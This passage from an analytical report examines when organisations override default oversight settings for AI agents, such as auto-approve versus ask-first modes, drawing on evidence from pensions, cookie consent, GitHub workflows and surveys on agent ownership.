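| High stakes | Stricter for the risky task | Limited to interviews and surveys |
| A previous incident | Stricter | Mixed |
| A named person responsible | Unclear | Conjecture |

The control has to be visible and easy to use. GitHub's permissions field takes only a few words to write, yet most workflows still lacked it in 2024. Even when a control is visible, a little extra effort can affect whether people use it, as it may have for drivers of the Volvo whose lane-system switch was in a menu. For an agent, the control could be a periodic message that shows an administrator the current mode and lets them change it with one click.

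Frequent use should make people more likely to change a default mainly when they notice its drawbacks each time. Experienced Claude Code users chose full auto-approve more often, although some may have preferred it from the start. In Switzerland, how much electricity customers used hardly affected whether they switched away from the green default. A company could therefore run thousands of agent sessions a day under an act-first default without becoming any more likely to review it.

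Law can make organisations change a default they would otherwise have kept. After Britain required employers to enrol eligible staff in a pension, participation more than doubled. But a legal duty doesn't guarantee good compliance. In 2019, European law already required consent for most tracking, yet more than half of the British websites that Nouwens and colleagues examined had optional boxes already ticked. Pension rules may have worked better because regulators could easily check whether an employer had enrolled its staff. If a law merely required "human oversight" of agents, organisations might comply by showing prompts that nobody reads.

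Kunsman, Magnussen and Zhou all kept closer control of actions that could do serious damage or affect other people, and most of the 203 surveyed developers wanted a check before changes to critical code. But the Hadoop users also had a lot to lose, and they kept the dangerous default because they had no warning of the risk. Whether people override a default probably depends on the danger they notice, which can be much smaller than the real danger.

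An incident can make people notice a danger. Koishybayev and colleagues describe how attackers used automatic workflows to mine cryptocurrency on GitHub's computers. GitHub then began requiring a project owner's approval before running new workflows from first-time contributors. It was paying for those computers, so it had an unusually direct reason to act.

Other organisations seem to have become more willing to take risks despite their problems. In Illumio's survey, 76% had experienced an AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year, and 56% were willing to accept more cyber risk than a year before. If both figures cover all respondents, at least 32% of organisations are in both groups. The warning signs may often have been minor, and an organisation can accept more risk overall while tightening one setting. Still, these answers don't fit well with a simple rule that incidents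 make organisations more cautious.

Naming a responsible person is the condition with the least evidence, because none of the sources cited here shows that owners change defaults more often. Many organisations haven't named anyone. In research from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Pogorelec reports that 37% of managers said AI had confused who owned a decision. Nandakumara argues that the business leader who approved an agent should answer for what it does. He told Zorz that financial regulators in Britain and Australia already expect a named person.

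Responsibility could also have the opposite effect. A manager who will take the blame for an accident may tighten an act-first setting, or may keep the developer's default so that the developer shares the blame. Under an ask-first default, the same manager may refuse to remove prompts that staff no longer read. A large company could test this by giving a randomly chosen half of its teams a named owner for their agents. After six months, it could compare how many teams in each half had reviewed their settings, and whether they had made them stricter or looser.
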